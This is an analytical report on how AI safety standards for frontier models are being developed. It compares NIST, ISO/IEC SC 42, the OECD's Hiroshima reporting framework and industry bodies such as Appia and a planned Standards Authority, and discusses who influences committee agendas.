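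Work related to both drafts continues. In 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations, the NIST AI Consortium. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one of the consortium's six task groups supports the testing draft, another will write templates for documenting datasets, models and tests, and a third will exchange ideas on measuring chemical and biological risks.

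NIST plans to submit the final testing draft to a standards organisation led by the private sector but has not named one. INCITS would be an obvious choice because of its role in SC 42, where NIST cannot submit a proposal in its own name.

The pilot has not been fast so far. NIST took 16 months from first announcing the project to releasing the first full draft on documentation, and the formal procedure has yet to begin. The method could still save time if a committee accepts most of the text, but if the committee reopens every definition, NIST's drafting time would be added to the years the committee takes.

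### The Frontier Model Forum's objection

The Frontier Model Forum liked much of NIST's testing outline. In it, NIST acknowledged that nobody can formally prove how a large model will behave, that tests usually produce probabilities, and that testers cannot easily examine such a model's parts separately. But in its comments of 12 September 2025, the Forum argued that NIST had paid too little attention to the more basic difficulty that testers do not know in advance everything they should test for in an advanced general-purpose model.

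The Forum contrasts a general-purpose model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The program always receives the same kind of image and answers the same question, so a hospital can count its errors on X-rays with known diagnoses. The general-purpose model might write a poem, find a flaw in a bank's software or explain a laboratory procedure, and its developer may discover some of these abilities only after training.

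The Forum therefore asked for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced models, drawing on its own technical reports. Those reports describe three kinds of capability assessment. The first compares a model with other models, tools or people, the second focuses on the hardest step in causing harm, and the third simulates a larger part of an attack. The Forum also wanted NIST to distinguish a bare model from a finished system with filters and other safeguards, and to require biologists or security specialists for subjects that need their expertise.

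These requests are sensible because a report is almost useless if it omits which version of the model the laboratory tested. Testing a chatbot with its safety filters on reveals little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, and testing the model without the filters may exaggerate the danger to ordinary users.

The Forum's request that testers consider "marginal" risk needs more care. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If the attackers in the cyberattack example would cause $8 million of damage a year without Model B, the model's marginal risk is $3 million instead of $11 million. This is a fair way to judge the first model of its kind.

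If a competitor releases an equally capable model and Model B's developer counts it among the existing tools, Model B adds almost no marginal risk. The competitor can make the same argument about its own model. The attackers still cause $11 million of damage, but neither company has to account for the increase. A standard that uses marginal risk should therefore set a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any model reached the threshold.

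NIST does not appear to have adopted the appendix. In August 2026 it was still describing a general framework that avoids specific methods, which leaves little room for the detailed guidance the Forum wanted. The final text could differ, since an outline is easy to extend. Meanwhile, the Forum may have found a better venue in the INCITS project, which has a place for much of the same material and covers all of risk management, while NIST's draft covers only testing.

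### The government's AI standards centre

NIST also houses the federal centre that tests advanced models. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

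The centre's latest name change came in the second half of 2026, as it still had its old name in July. NIST updated its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) on 30 September, and the press was using the centre's new name by 12 October. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the centre deals only with machines that surpass humans. In November the United States tried to add the term to ITU's resolution on AI.

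NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate to serve as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for possible backdoors, and works with other agencies on evaluation methods.

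The centre has a smaller part in standards than its name suggests. It works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards, but it has no vote at ISO or IEC. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China, none of which mentioned standards.

The centre's mandate is also to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". That wording could make it harder for ANSI to win votes in SC 42, because delegates who suspect that an American text on frontier risk is meant to secure U.S. dominance have a reason to look for a different text.

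The centre is poorly equipped to dominate in any case. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. It has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and dismissed one within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then.

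Control over the centre may be moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to transfer three senior officials there. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, two anonymous former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters expect the change to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings.

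The same story's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad, since NIST has announced a guide from the centre, under its new name, on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. Members of Congress have raised a more specific complaint, asking since August why the centre no longer releases its evaluation reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. If those reports remain secret, the INCITS group will have to rely more heavily on developers' own accounts of how their tests and thresholds work.

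## Reporting frameworks outside the formal bodies and how their mandates differ

Since February 2025, developers have been able to describe their tests and thresholds publicly through the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework, without waiting for INCITS or SC 42. The OECD runs this voluntary questionnaire at the request of the G7. Some developers are also founding their own industry bodies. Neither route needs a ballot at ISO or IEC, so both can move faster, but they lack the authority that a ballot brings.

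### A government framework that companies fill in

Governments created the framework, although the reports come from companies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then called on the OECD to develop a way to monitor whether organisations applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). According to Brookings, an American think tank, the OECD ran a pilot in summer 2024, took feedback from industry, academia and civil society, and launched the framework at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025.

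Companies had some influence on the questions. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* acknowledges that "leading AI developers" informed the organisation's work. Their involvement is sensible for a voluntary questionnaire, but it makes the OECD less likely to ask for anything the largest developers refuse to disclose.

OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to be based in an eligible jurisdiction, answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the jurisdiction is eligible, that every question is answered and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes every report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", but says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with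 the code.

The OECD can remove an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. OECD staff do not assess the substance of reports, so they would normally have to learn of a false answer from a regulator, a journalist or an employee.

### What the OECD asks

OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0*, the current questionnaire, has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. Respondents first state whether they develop models, develop applications, deploy AI systems or do several of these. The questions fall under seven themes:

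| Theme | Examples of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How the organisation classifies risks, when it considers a severe risk "unreasonable", how it looks for new risks |
| Risk management and information security | How it isolates systems during tests, who has access to model weights, how it controls AI agents |
| Transparency reporting | Which test results and risk policies it publishes, how it shares evaluation results |
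| Governance and incident management | Which bodies oversee AI risk, how staff record and follow up incidents |
| Content authentication | How users can tell that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | What it funds in safety, security and related fields |
| Human and global interests | What it does for digital literacy and public benefit |

The OECD asks about an organisation's practices, not about particular models. A developer with a carefully tested flagship model and a hastily tested small one can describe its usual process, and readers cannot tell which model went through all of it. On incidents, the OECD asks whether the organisation has ways of receiving and sharing reports, and with whom, but not how many incidents there were or what happened in them. ISO/IEC 25870 could help to fill that gap.

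The G7's reporting framework has no question about training compute. The closest question is whether the organisation pursues research or investment on environmental matters, with energy use and computational efficiency as examples. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and one that has never trained a model could both answer yes. The framework therefore has no counterpart to the EU AI Act's duties to record or notify training compute.

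### From the first reports to version 2.0

By the end of September 2025, 20 organisations had submitted reports, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (Hersey, 2025, *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*). The number reached 25 by the end of the year. The reports varied widely in length and content. Amazon's was 23 pages long, the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi's was 18, and that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, was 10 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Hersey attributes the variation in content partly to the unstructured form.

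*Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, called the first year's result modest for a G7 project. Twenty-five reports are very few if the framework is meant to set a general norm among companies that use AI, but if it is meant to support oversight of frontier models, it matters more that several of the largest developers took part.

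To broaden participation, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) describes the new version as simpler and more structured, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, and questions are marked by role so that a company that only deploys AI can skip parts meant for model developers. The OECD also added questions on AI agents.

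Tick-boxes make it much easier to count answers across reports. In 2025, counting the organisations that hired outside red teams would have meant reading 25 prose reports and interpreting each one. But a tick does not show the quality of the work. A two-hour exercise by one consultant and a three-month exercise by a specialist laboratory both count as "independent third-party red teaming".

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic, which reported in 2025, was not among them. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September so it could include them in its next analysis.

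### What the reports of 2026 contain

*Inside AI risk management*, the first analysis, by three OECD staff members, counts 31 reports from June to September 2026, more than in all of 2025. Even if all 31 came from organisations that had pledged to report, about 20 pledges were still unmet. The OECD published the analysis on 23 November 2026 and plans a longer report based on submissions up to 15 January 2027.

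The paper treats the reports as evidence of how organisations put their AI governance commitments into practice. This is a little generous, because the OECD has not verified the answers. The reports are good evidence of what organisations are willing to say about themselves in public, though a company that misdescribes its practices under its own name takes some legal and reputational risk.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a follow-up of 1 December, gives counts that the new format makes possible. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and sixteen describe how agents fit into their risk management over a system's lifecycle.

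Only eight describe assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the software it connects to. The Matplotlib case showed that this is the kind of assessment agents need most. The totals do not separate frontier developers from companies that bought an agent for customer service, so they can't show which group is behind.

The framework also overlaps with European law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the questionnaire with the EU AI Act and its code of practice in June 2026. Its OECD paper, *Bridging frameworks*, reports that 80 per cent of the questions concern subjects that the EU rules cover, and that 58 per cent of those questions, or about 46 per cent of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. A company can therefore reuse much of its European paperwork, but the AI Office keeps most of what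 it receives confidential, while the OECD publishes everything. The OECD warns on its website that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

### Appia: from standards to checks

The Linux Foundation hosts the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards and other established frameworks into practical assessment criteria.

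A management standard might require a company to assess the risks of its AI systems "at planned intervals". An assessor needs something more specific to look for, such as the date of the last risk assessment, who approved it and the changes that followed. If two assessors use different lists, the same company can pass with one and fail with the other, a problem that shared criteria would reduce.

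OpenAI also expects the evidence to be reusable. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model could rely on an assessment of the model and pay only to have its own additions assessed. This would avoid much repeated work, as long as the first assessment covered the conditions in which the bank uses the model.

Whoever writes the criteria has considerable power over the standard. If the criterion for "assess the risks" is only that a document with that title exists, the requirement means very little, whatever the national bodies intended when they voted for it. Those bodies would have no vote on Appia's criteria. OpenAI, a founder of Appia, is also one of the companies whose systems assessors would check. Its announcement doesn't cover the voting rules or the consequences of failing an assessment.

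The Linux Foundation has already brought one consortium's text, the Green Software Foundation's carbon specification, into ISO/IEC, so it knows how to do the same for Appia, though nobody appears to have announced such a plan. OpenAI also takes part directly in SC 42.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, no launch had been confirmed. OpenAI has confirmed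 the project, but most of the details come from anonymous sources, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her publication had not verified them.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted a body with federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of an article in The Information, reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

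According to 李, the working group has four tasks in mind for the authority:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer releases a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- running a qualification system for independent auditors

The working group has not settled who could become a member, which models would count as "frontier", or how the authority would divide the work with the federal testing centre, which was still called CAISI at the time. Some members want the authority to run tests itself because they doubt that the centre has enough resources. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is probably too small. The group does not expect Meta and many developers of open-source models to join the first round of evaluations, although the authority's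 standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks that decide this, so its founders could set the threshold for their competitors.

The authority is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA's strength comes largely from the law. Most American brokers that deal with the public must belong to it to stay in business, a federal agency approves its rules, and it can fine members or bar them from the industry. An AI developer could leave the planned authority at any time, unless customers, insurers or a later law made membership worth keeping.

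The comparison with FINRA is misleading for now. Without legal backing, the authority would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum with auditors added. The auditors would still be an improvement, because the Forum publishes practices but does not check whether its members follow them.

### Proposals for standards led by governments

In September 2026, OpenAI also called on the United States to lead an international effort on technical safety standards for frontier AI, including systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build its successors. NDTV Profit reports that the standards could cover measuring capabilities, evaluating progress towards self-improvement, human oversight of automated research, and incident reporting with common severity levels and thresholds.

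OpenAI's reason resembles the one SC 42 gave for its incident format. If countries differ in their evaluations, reporting requirements and definitions of an incident, they will find it hard to compare risks that cross borders. But OpenAI would start from national AI safety institutes and other technical bodies, using existing networks of countries such as India, Japan, the UK, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea. These institutes employ people to test advanced models, and few standards committees have such members. They lack voting rules like ISO's, though, and China is not among the countries OpenAI suggested. A standard from this group could therefore be technically better than one from SC 42 but have less claim to be international.

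OpenAI stressed that the standards would not automatically create licensing, pre-release reviews or approval requirements. This is true of almost any standard, and it gives little indication of what governments would eventually do. A government could later refer to a standard in a law, and a common severity scale would make that easier because legislators could write "level 3 and above" instead of drafting a definition.

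The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has a more gradual plan. In October 2026 it set out to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. It can draw on its own tests. OpenAI says its work with the British and American institutes on capability assessments and safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems.

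Working in this order lets the institute discover that a method fails before dozens of countries have agreed on it, but the formal procedure starts late. The institute would probably have to persuade BSI to submit the practice as a proposal, and the usual ballot and drafting would follow. None of this is certain, since the plan says only that the practice could inform standards.

Other governments have asked for common standards without choosing anyone to write them. In November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to develop and follow common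 technical standards. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge. The companies could use the Hiroshima questionnaire for part of the disclosure, but it contains no technical standard.

### The mandates compared

The table uses the ordinary procedure for each body and the position in early December 2026.

| | ISO/IEC | ITU-T | Hiroshima framework | Appia Foundation | Standards Authority (planned) |
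|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Agreement among national bodies | UN agency whose members are governments | G7 request to the OECD | Agreement among its founders | Agreement among three companies |
| Who sets the questions | Experts in working groups | Study group members | OECD, with advice from developers | The foundation | A working group so far |
| Who votes | National bodies | Usually nobody; decisions are by consensus | No ballot | Not in OpenAI's announcement | Undecided |
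| Who checks the answers | Certification bodies, if a company hires one | Nobody at ITU | OECD staff, for completeness only | Third-party assessors | Auditors that it qualifies |
| Publication | The standard; a company's results usually stay private | The Recommendation; results usually stay private | Every report in full | Open specifications; no stated rule for results | Undecided |
| Speed of revision | Up to three years, or four with an extension | About two years in recent AI projects | 15 months from the first version to the second | No record yet | No record yet |
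| Sanction | None from ISO or IEC; a company can lose a certificate | None | Removal from the list | Not in OpenAI's announcement | Undecided |

The 15 months between the two versions of the Hiroshima questionnaire would be very fast for ISO. The OECD could add questions on agents while SC 42's project on testing chatbots was still being drafted. But quick revision makes trends harder to follow. Most answers from 2025 are free text, many from 2026 are ticked boxes, and the respondents have changed. If a larger share of organisations reports external testing in 2026, the cause could be better practice, a different group of companies or the presence of a box to tick.

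Formal standards have the advantage in checking compliance, because a market for such checks already exists. On 14 October 2026 BSI announced three AI assessments, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One covers how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, and companies that pass receive a certificate. BSI based it on NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Both are guidance, so the assessor has to judge how well a company manages its risks and can't just work through a list of requirements. BSI is also the British national standards body, and it helps write some of the standards it sells certificates for.

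The source of authority matters most when a government wants to make a practice compulsory. An ISO/IEC standard gives a regulator a defence against trade complaints. The Hiroshima questionnaire would probably not provide one, because the G7 is a closed group and the WTO's principles call for openness to all members. Texts from the industry bodies have an even weaker claim to provide that defence. A government can still copy them into law, but it would itself have to justify the choice.

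### One dangerous-capability test, three kinds of disclosure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help amateurs produce a dangerous pathogen. It gives 80 volunteers a harmless substitute task. Of the 40 who use the model with its safety filters off, 10 succeed. Of the 40 who have only a search engine, 4 succeed. The developer's frontier safety framework requires extra safeguards if a model at least doubles the success rate. The rate is 25 per cent with the model and 10 per cent without it, so the developer strengthens the filters and releases the model in May.

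An outside expert would want to see the figures as well as the conclusion. If the model made no difference, groups this small would still show a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The developer was right to be cautious, but someone who read only "the model increased success by 150 per cent" would think the result much firmer than it is.

#### Under a formal standard

No ISO/IEC standard covers such a trial. The draft 42119-8 covers written prompts and answers, not volunteers in a laboratory. If SC 42 wrote a standard for reporting capability tests, it could require each report to include the model version, the state of the filters, the number and training of the volunteers, the time they had, and the successes in each group. An auditor could then compare the report with the developer's records.

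The developer's report would be the most informative of the three, but the public might never see it because the standard would not require anyone to publish the result. The standard would also come years too late for this model.

#### In the OECD questionnaire

The developer could report the same trial to the OECD straight away. These are the main questions that apply:

| Question | The developer's answer | What a reader learns |
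|---|---|---|
| 1: How do you classify risks? | Ticks the box for capability thresholds that require safeguards | Such thresholds exist |
| 1A: When is a severe risk "unreasonable"? | Explains the doubling rule | The threshold, if the developer chooses to give it |
| 2: How do you find and evaluate risks? | Ticks structured techniques for exploring a model's behaviour | The type of test |
| 2A: How do you decide on deployment? | Describes who approved the release and the evidence they needed | The process, but not necessarily this decision |
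| 15A: What do you publish? | Ticks summaries of safety evaluations and links to a page | Whatever is on that page |
| 16: How do you share evaluation results? | Ticks public documentation and protected sharing | Some results may have gone only to selected recipients |

The developer can answer all of this truthfully without giving the numbers 10, 4 or 40. A competitor that had two engineers spend an afternoon on the same question could give the same answers, and OECD staff would accept both reports if their links worked. The OECD's form is still the only one of the three that both already exists and guarantees publication. But if the developer had filed its annual report in April, it would not have to mention the new test until the following April, 11 months after the release.

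#### Through an industry body

If the planned Standards Authority develops as reported, it could act before the release. It could require members to run the test, set minimum group sizes and have a qualified auditor examine the results in April. The auditor might ask for more volunteers, because 40 per group is too few to answer the question. The authority could also compare results across members, which neither ISO nor the OECD does.

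Appia would give the auditor a checklist. OpenAI has described what it thinks reports on frontier tests should disclose: the system tested, its access to tools, the methods used to bring out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Appia could turn each item into a criterion. For "system tested", the auditor would confirm that the developer named the exact version and stated that the filters were off.

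It is unclear who would see the auditor's findings. If the authority kept them confidential, members would have less reason to hide a bad result from it, but the public would have to trust a body that the developers founded. If the developer ignored the auditor and released the model, the authority would have no announced power to respond.

A developer could serve all three by writing one test report to a common format, giving it to the auditor before the release and linking to it in its answer to question 15A. The OECD could encourage this on its own by asking developers for a link to the full test report for each frontier model they released that year. Developers might have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but those details rarely include the number of volunteers or the number who succeeded.

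## Who shapes the agenda, and whether frontier topics belong in formal bodies

An industry body could check a dangerous-capability test before a model's release, while SC 42 would need years to write a standard for one. Roberts and Ziosi concluded from their interview study that formal standards bodies should still work on frontier topics, but that other organisations should handle the fastest-moving details. Their interviewees also described who has influence in the existing committees.

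### Fifty interviews about fairness

Roberts and Ziosi published the study as a working paper in May 2025. To get the widest possible range of views, they interviewed people who write standards at formal bodies, people at competing organisations such as consortia, and people in government and business who use standards. The first group knows the procedures best but has an interest in keeping standards work at the formal bodies. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

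ISO supported the research with a grant. The study is critical enough of ISO that this is not a great worry, although its recommendation leaves ISO with a secure role. A bigger limitation is that there is little public data on who drafts or adopts standards, so outsiders can't easily check what the interviewees said.

The interviews centred on one case, fairness in large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that it represents other topics. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise because countries' laws conflict. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If an AI system shortlists 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, the ratio is 76 per cent and the system fails the test. One interviewee said that deploying a system built to a standard with this rule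 would be illegal in the UK.

Training compute raises no such conflict. The EU and California set different thresholds, but both count operations, so one counting method could serve both. Incident reports fall in between, since an incident's date is a fact but its severity is partly a judgement. Capability thresholds are closest to fairness because they depend on how much risk a society will accept. The study's findings about values therefore apply much more to capability thresholds than to compute. Its findings about time, money and procedure should apply to all these topics, because the same committees would do the work.

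### Influence through several national bodies

Each country has one vote in SC 42, but a multinational can take part in more than one country. Interviewees said that some big technology companies place experts in several national committees, which lets them influence several votes. A foreign company can easily join the American committee. In April 2024, INCITS listed Philips and units of Nokia, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric among its participants. These companies have real business in the United States, and the list doesn't show whether any of them coordinates its positions across countries.

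A company with such a network would find it easier to block a standard than to pass one. If 40 countries vote on an enquiry draft, 11 votes against will stop it, because that is more than a quarter. If ten of them abstain, only 30 votes count and eight against are enough. Interviewees said members from the Global South often abstain because they have taken less part in the work. Their abstentions give the remaining votes more weight, including those of countries where multinationals are active.

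Civil society groups and small firms also lack the time and money to take part properly. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is half the maximum length of an ISO project. Another compared well-paid corporate specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. The 80 hours may be an exaggeration, but even at 40 a specialist would put in eight times as many hours.

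Formal access is less of a problem. In June 2026 ISO listed 25 organisations with category A liaison status at SC 42, including Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. But that status helps only organisations that have someone to send. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, and academic credit for standards work, as there is for citations. They also favour NIST's zero drafts, which let outsiders comment early, but some civil society interviewees thought that anything short of full participation would give them no real influence.

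European countries have an advantage of their own because their national bodies vote in both SC 42 and the European committee, JTC 21. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* reports complaints that this gives them "two bites at the cherry". At the ITU, where Chinese organisations back most of the energy-efficiency projects, influence depends even more on who participates.

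### Two counts of one European committee

JTC 21 has the best data on participation of any committee, although the figures appear to contradict each other. *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) identified 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Together, these two groups made up 55 per cent of the members, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies.

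The European Commission described the mix of experts differently in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independents, the companies' share would fall to 38 per cent and everyone else's would rise to 62 per cent. But a consultant may be working for a technology company, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. The Commission has no official data, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

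The Commission argues that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include companies, but not to keep their names secret. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

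Smaller interests have some power in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives these two, the trade unions and the environmental group ECOS a combined total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not just AI. ECOS would be an obvious advocate for energy reporting, but the Commission says ECOS seems to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

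### OpenAI's move into SC 42

Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies took little part in formal standards work. These companies had no tradition of doing so and little reason to start, since their products work without ISO standards.

In June 2026, OpenAI said that it participates in SC 42, but did not say when it started or in what role. Its employees probably serve as experts for a national body. INCITS's April 2024 list did not include OpenAI or Google, but a month later INCITS's *AI* named a Google employee as the committee's vice-chair, so the list is too incomplete to prove that anyone was absent.

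OpenAI most likely joined or became more active after the interviews. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, which would have given the company a stronger reason to care about standards. That would fit the study's explanation that companies are drawn to safety standards only under outside pressure.

OpenAI's participation brings expertise to SC 42, but it also adds another well-funded company to the participants. OpenAI says it takes part in eight other consortia and standards groups. A developer with so many options can take each topic to the organisation whose rules best suit its interests, which Roberts and Ziosi call "forum shopping".

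### The case for dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi's argument has five premises:

1. Formal bodies work by consensus, and an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months.
2. Methods for testing frontier models and correcting their faults change faster than that.
3. AI standards need more detailed documents beneath them than most product standards do. A manufacturer can build a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and strength, but a developer told to "evaluate the model" still has to choose a test.
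4. Consortia and AI safety institutes employ people who design such tests, and can update them without an international vote.
5. Formal bodies have standing with governments, broad membership and established certification, which the newer organisations mostly lack.

They conclude that formal bodies should standardise settled processes, which they call "trailing-edge" issues, and partner with the organisations that write "leading-edge" specifications. For example, an ISO/IEC standard could require a safety evaluation, and MLCommons could supply the benchmark. ISO has been moving towards settled subjects since the 1990s, after newer organisations took over writing internet standards.

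The first premise, that formal bodies work slowly, is sound. SC 42's incident format will take at least 27 months from registration, and its report on benchmarking took more than three years.

The second argument is convincing for tests but weaker for reporting. Today's red-teaming prompts may be useless in three years, but a test report will still need to include the model version and the number of attempts. For training compute, the unit and basic formulas are stable, but the treatment of synthetic data and distillation is not. A formal standard could therefore fix the unit and require developers to list what they counted, while shorter documents could cover new techniques.

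The argument also needs a way to decide when a topic is settled, which Roberts and Ziosi don't provide. A developer that dislikes a requirement can always say the science is not ready, while a committee that has already written a draft has a strong incentive to say it is.

### Faster procedures and their price

Formal bodies could work faster, and ISO and IEC already have quicker routes for finished texts. Roberts and Ziosi, however, consider these routes still too slow for AI and more open to corporate capture because they involve less scrutiny. The Green Software Foundation's carbon specification hardly changed on its way through one of them, the PAS route, which supports the point about scrutiny. The specification is not evidence of capture, since its ban on counting carbon offsets does little to benefit the companies that wrote it.

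Shorter votes would speed up standards only a little. In a 36-month ISO project, the minimum periods for comments and votes after registration add up to 26 weeks, about a sixth of the total. Most of the rest goes to drafting and argument. The European committee CEN has cut its final vote to four weeks, and in most cases its vote on new proposals too, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*. It also lets working groups start drafting while the vote on a proposal is still under way, which is a more promising change.

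In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC gave six drafts of the delayed AI Act standards to a small group of experts. They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if the public enquiry had a positive result, and said the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious flaw that a consumer group had already pointed out.

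Several key people involved opposed the use of selected experts, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that several committee members feared the measures would undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary.

The hurry also limited which topics could get onto the agenda. According to ETUC, the technical board decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone all new AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the committee had worked through the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The request does not cover general-purpose models, so a proposal on counting training compute would have had to wait. The environmental standard prEN 18287 has a start date six days after the decision, so the pause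 probably did not apply to projects already in the system.

Openness also slows the work. Slides published by the Council of the EU list the many experts new to standards drafting among the issues behind the European delay. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had also seen newcomers reopen questions that the group had almost settled. Training and early comment rounds might reduce the delay, but a committee that brings in many inexperienced people can't expect to finish sooner.

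### What consortia and safety institutes lack

Another reply is that the faster organisations also have serious weaknesses. Without outside pressure, a consortium has as little reason to write a strict safety standard as a company has to adopt one. Roberts and Ziosi themselves use this argument against replacing formal bodies altogether.

Narrow membership is the other weakness. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write frontier safety standards with the help of government institutes. The first is the 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, an agreement from a May 2024 government summit.

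| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Current members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

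The scores are the paper's own judgements, not measurements, but it is believable that no group scores high on all three. The subjects the paper suggests for each group are less convincing. It assigns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to the slowest group with the least expertise, even though the field is young. Roberts and Ziosi would do the opposite, and they seem right on this point.

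The partnerships that Roberts and Ziosi want are still patchy. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, have liaison status at SC 42. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any AI safety institute was on the committee's liaison list in June 2026.

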